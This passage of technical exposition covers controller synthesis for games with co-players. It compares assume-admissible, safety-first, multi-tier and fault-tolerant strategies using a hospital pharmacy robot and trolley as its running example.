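For the third step, the agent must force (Φⱼ for every co-player j) → ψ. The designer must compute the conditions Φⱼ on the full game, before the deletions. Otherwise, a co-player that no longer had to fear a reckless move by the agent might gain a guaranteed win, and some of its sensible precautions would then count as dominated. The proof would then rely on the co-players knowing about the agent's safety rule. By Berwanger's result, if the third step has a solution, it also has one that no other strategy using the remaining moves dominates. With such a solution, the agent makes its best effort at ψ after a breach, within the limits of safety.

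Suppose the hospital builds a hatch between the pharmacy and the ward. The pharmacy robot can still send the trolley to the landing, where the ward robot must either return it or push it down the stairs. It can now also send the trolley to the hatch, where the ward robot can return it or keep it. The pharmacy robot has to make deliveries again and again (ψ) without the trolley ever falling (S). The ward robot still needs the trolley to be in the pharmacy infinitely often, so keeping it at the hatch forever is a dominated strategy.

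| Route | If the ward robot avoids dominated strategies | Worst case otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | deliveries continue forever | the trolley falls down the stairs |
| Hatch | deliveries continue forever | deliveries stop, but the trolley is intact |

The plain assume-admissible rule accepts either route. The layered design deletes the move to the landing and leaves the hatch.

Without the hatch, the layered design has no solution. The pharmacy robot can guarantee that the trolley will not fall only by never sending it out, and then it makes no deliveries. The plain rule has a solution, which is to trust the ward robot. The same problem arises at the narrow doorway if the delivery robot must avoid collisions whatever the cleaner does. It has to wait as long as the cleaner might go through, even though a cleaner whose goal is to avoid collisions would let it pass.

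Putting safety first never deprives the agent of a win that it could have forced, because a strategy that forces both S and ψ also forces S and so stays inside W. It can put the agent at a disadvantage only at value 0, where the agent may have to refuse a risk that would probably have succeeded. If the risky move is the only one that leaves any chance of achieving ψ, refusing it is dominated for the combined objective. This refusal does not harm the co-players' guarantees if they all use strategies that satisfy the assume-admissible rule. The agent then achieves its whole objective without ever lowering its value, and Brenguier and colleagues proved that, for any such play, some admissible strategy could have produced it.

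The designer should therefore include in S only requirements whose violation the hospital could not tolerate. "Never drop the trolley" may belong there, but "never be late" probably does not, since almost any co-player can cause a delay.

GR(1) specifications offer part of this protection. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that the system must keep its safety guarantees even if the environment later violates an assumption that something will eventually happen. However, GR(1) allows the system to make an unsafe move once the environment has violated a safety assumption. The layered design forbids unsafe moves in both cases.

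### Goals with more than two levels

A designer may want more levels than "safe" and "successful". *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* uses a list of objectives, each stricter than the one before. At every point, the agent enforces the strictest objective it can. Among the moves that preserve this guarantee, it chooses one that keeps the strictest possible further objective achievable if the environment cooperates.

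In the paper's example, a cleaning robot should at least clean office D. It would be better to clean lab II as well, and best to clean the lab before the office. The robot can reach office D through other offices, but the lab is behind security gates that the building manager may close at any time. A best-effort strategy for cleaning both rooms might go to the lab first and end up locked in, with office D still dirty. A best-effort strategy for cleaning office D might stop once the office is clean. The adaptive strategy cleans office D and then goes on to the lab if the gates are open.

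Like the pharmacy robot, this robot gives up its best outcome, the lab before the office, even on days when the manager would have left the gates open. The method also does not use the manager's objective. If the engineers knew that the manager wanted the lab clean, the assume-admissible rule might let them guarantee the second objective, which the adaptive strategy cannot.

An adaptive strategy always exists. Computing one requires solving a number of games quadratic in the number of objectives, and the worst-case complexity in the length of the formulas is the same as for ordinary synthesis. However, when the agent cannot enforce even the easiest objective, the definition requires it to pursue the strictest one that is still possible, even if that objective needs much more help from other agents than an easier one would.

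### How many faults a strategy can survive

Another way to compare strategies is to count the faults they can tolerate. This needs neither a probability of error nor a co-player's objective. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, study games in which the agent's move occasionally has a different result from the intended one. They call such an event a disturbance and assume nothing about how often it happens. A position belongs to one of three classes if the agent can win from it without disturbances:

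- The agent can tolerate only a fixed number of disturbances, which may be zero.
- It can tolerate any finite number, but not infinitely many.
- It can tolerate infinitely many.

In one illustration, a father repeatedly asks his daughter Alice to fetch water in a clay jug. If she goes herself, nothing can go wrong. If she sends the older of her brothers, her father may be annoyed, which is acceptable as long as it does not happen infinitely often. If she sends the younger one, he may break the jug, which is unacceptable even once.

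Disturbances in this model affect only the agent's own moves, so the model does not directly cover a co-player's mistakes. In the hospital, though, the engineers could treat "send the trolley and get it back" as one action of the pharmacy robot and a fault by the ward robot as a disturbance of that action. The landing route then tolerates no faults. If a fault at the hatch means that the ward robot keeps the trolley for one more round, the hatch route tolerates any finite number of faults but not infinitely many, because the trolley might then never come back.

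Neider and colleagues' algorithm finds a strategy that tolerates as many disturbances as possible from every position. It does this by repeatedly solving games without disturbances, and the extra work is only polynomial. For parity objectives, the resulting strategy needs no memory. The plain assume-admissible rule doesn't distinguish between the landing and the hatch, so counting how many disturbances each of its solutions tolerates could help a designer choose among them.

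Bloem and colleagues describe controllers that keep all their guarantees as long as at most k violations of the assumption occur between quiet periods long enough for recovery. Other controllers may break their safety guarantees after a violation, but only finitely often if the violations eventually stop. Since any violation might be the last, the controller must be able to recover after each one.

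With several co-players, a designer can count faulty agents instead of faults, although this extension is not in the papers. Suppose the hospital wants its delivery robot to succeed even if any one of the contractor's ten cleaners malfunctions completely. The robot must then achieve its objective on every play that satisfies Φⱼ for at least nine of them. This condition depends only on each cleaner's objective and the game graph, so the algorithm can build it from its existing formulas. It is harder to satisfy than the ordinary rule, and the robot may have no strategy that satisfies it if a single cleaner can block the only corridor.

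Engineers can also change the specification after a breach. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) starts from a violation trace, a finite record of behaviour that the original assumptions excluded. The aim is to weaken the assumptions enough to allow this behaviour, and to find guarantees that the system can still meet under them, while preserving as much of the original intent as possible. Without that last requirement, a specification that assumes nothing and guarantees nothing would be acceptable. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models to repair robot controllers after such violations, and mentions earlier work that gives the robot new skills to complete its task despite the violation. In the trolley game, learning to use a hatch would be such a skill.

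If no repair is available, the agent can call for help. Bloem and colleagues describe a controller that compares the environment's behaviour with a strategy that would defeat the controller, and alerts a human operator at least a given number of steps before a failure becomes possible. The trolley is only one move from the stairs once it is on the landing, so the pharmacy robot would have to call the operator before sending it out.
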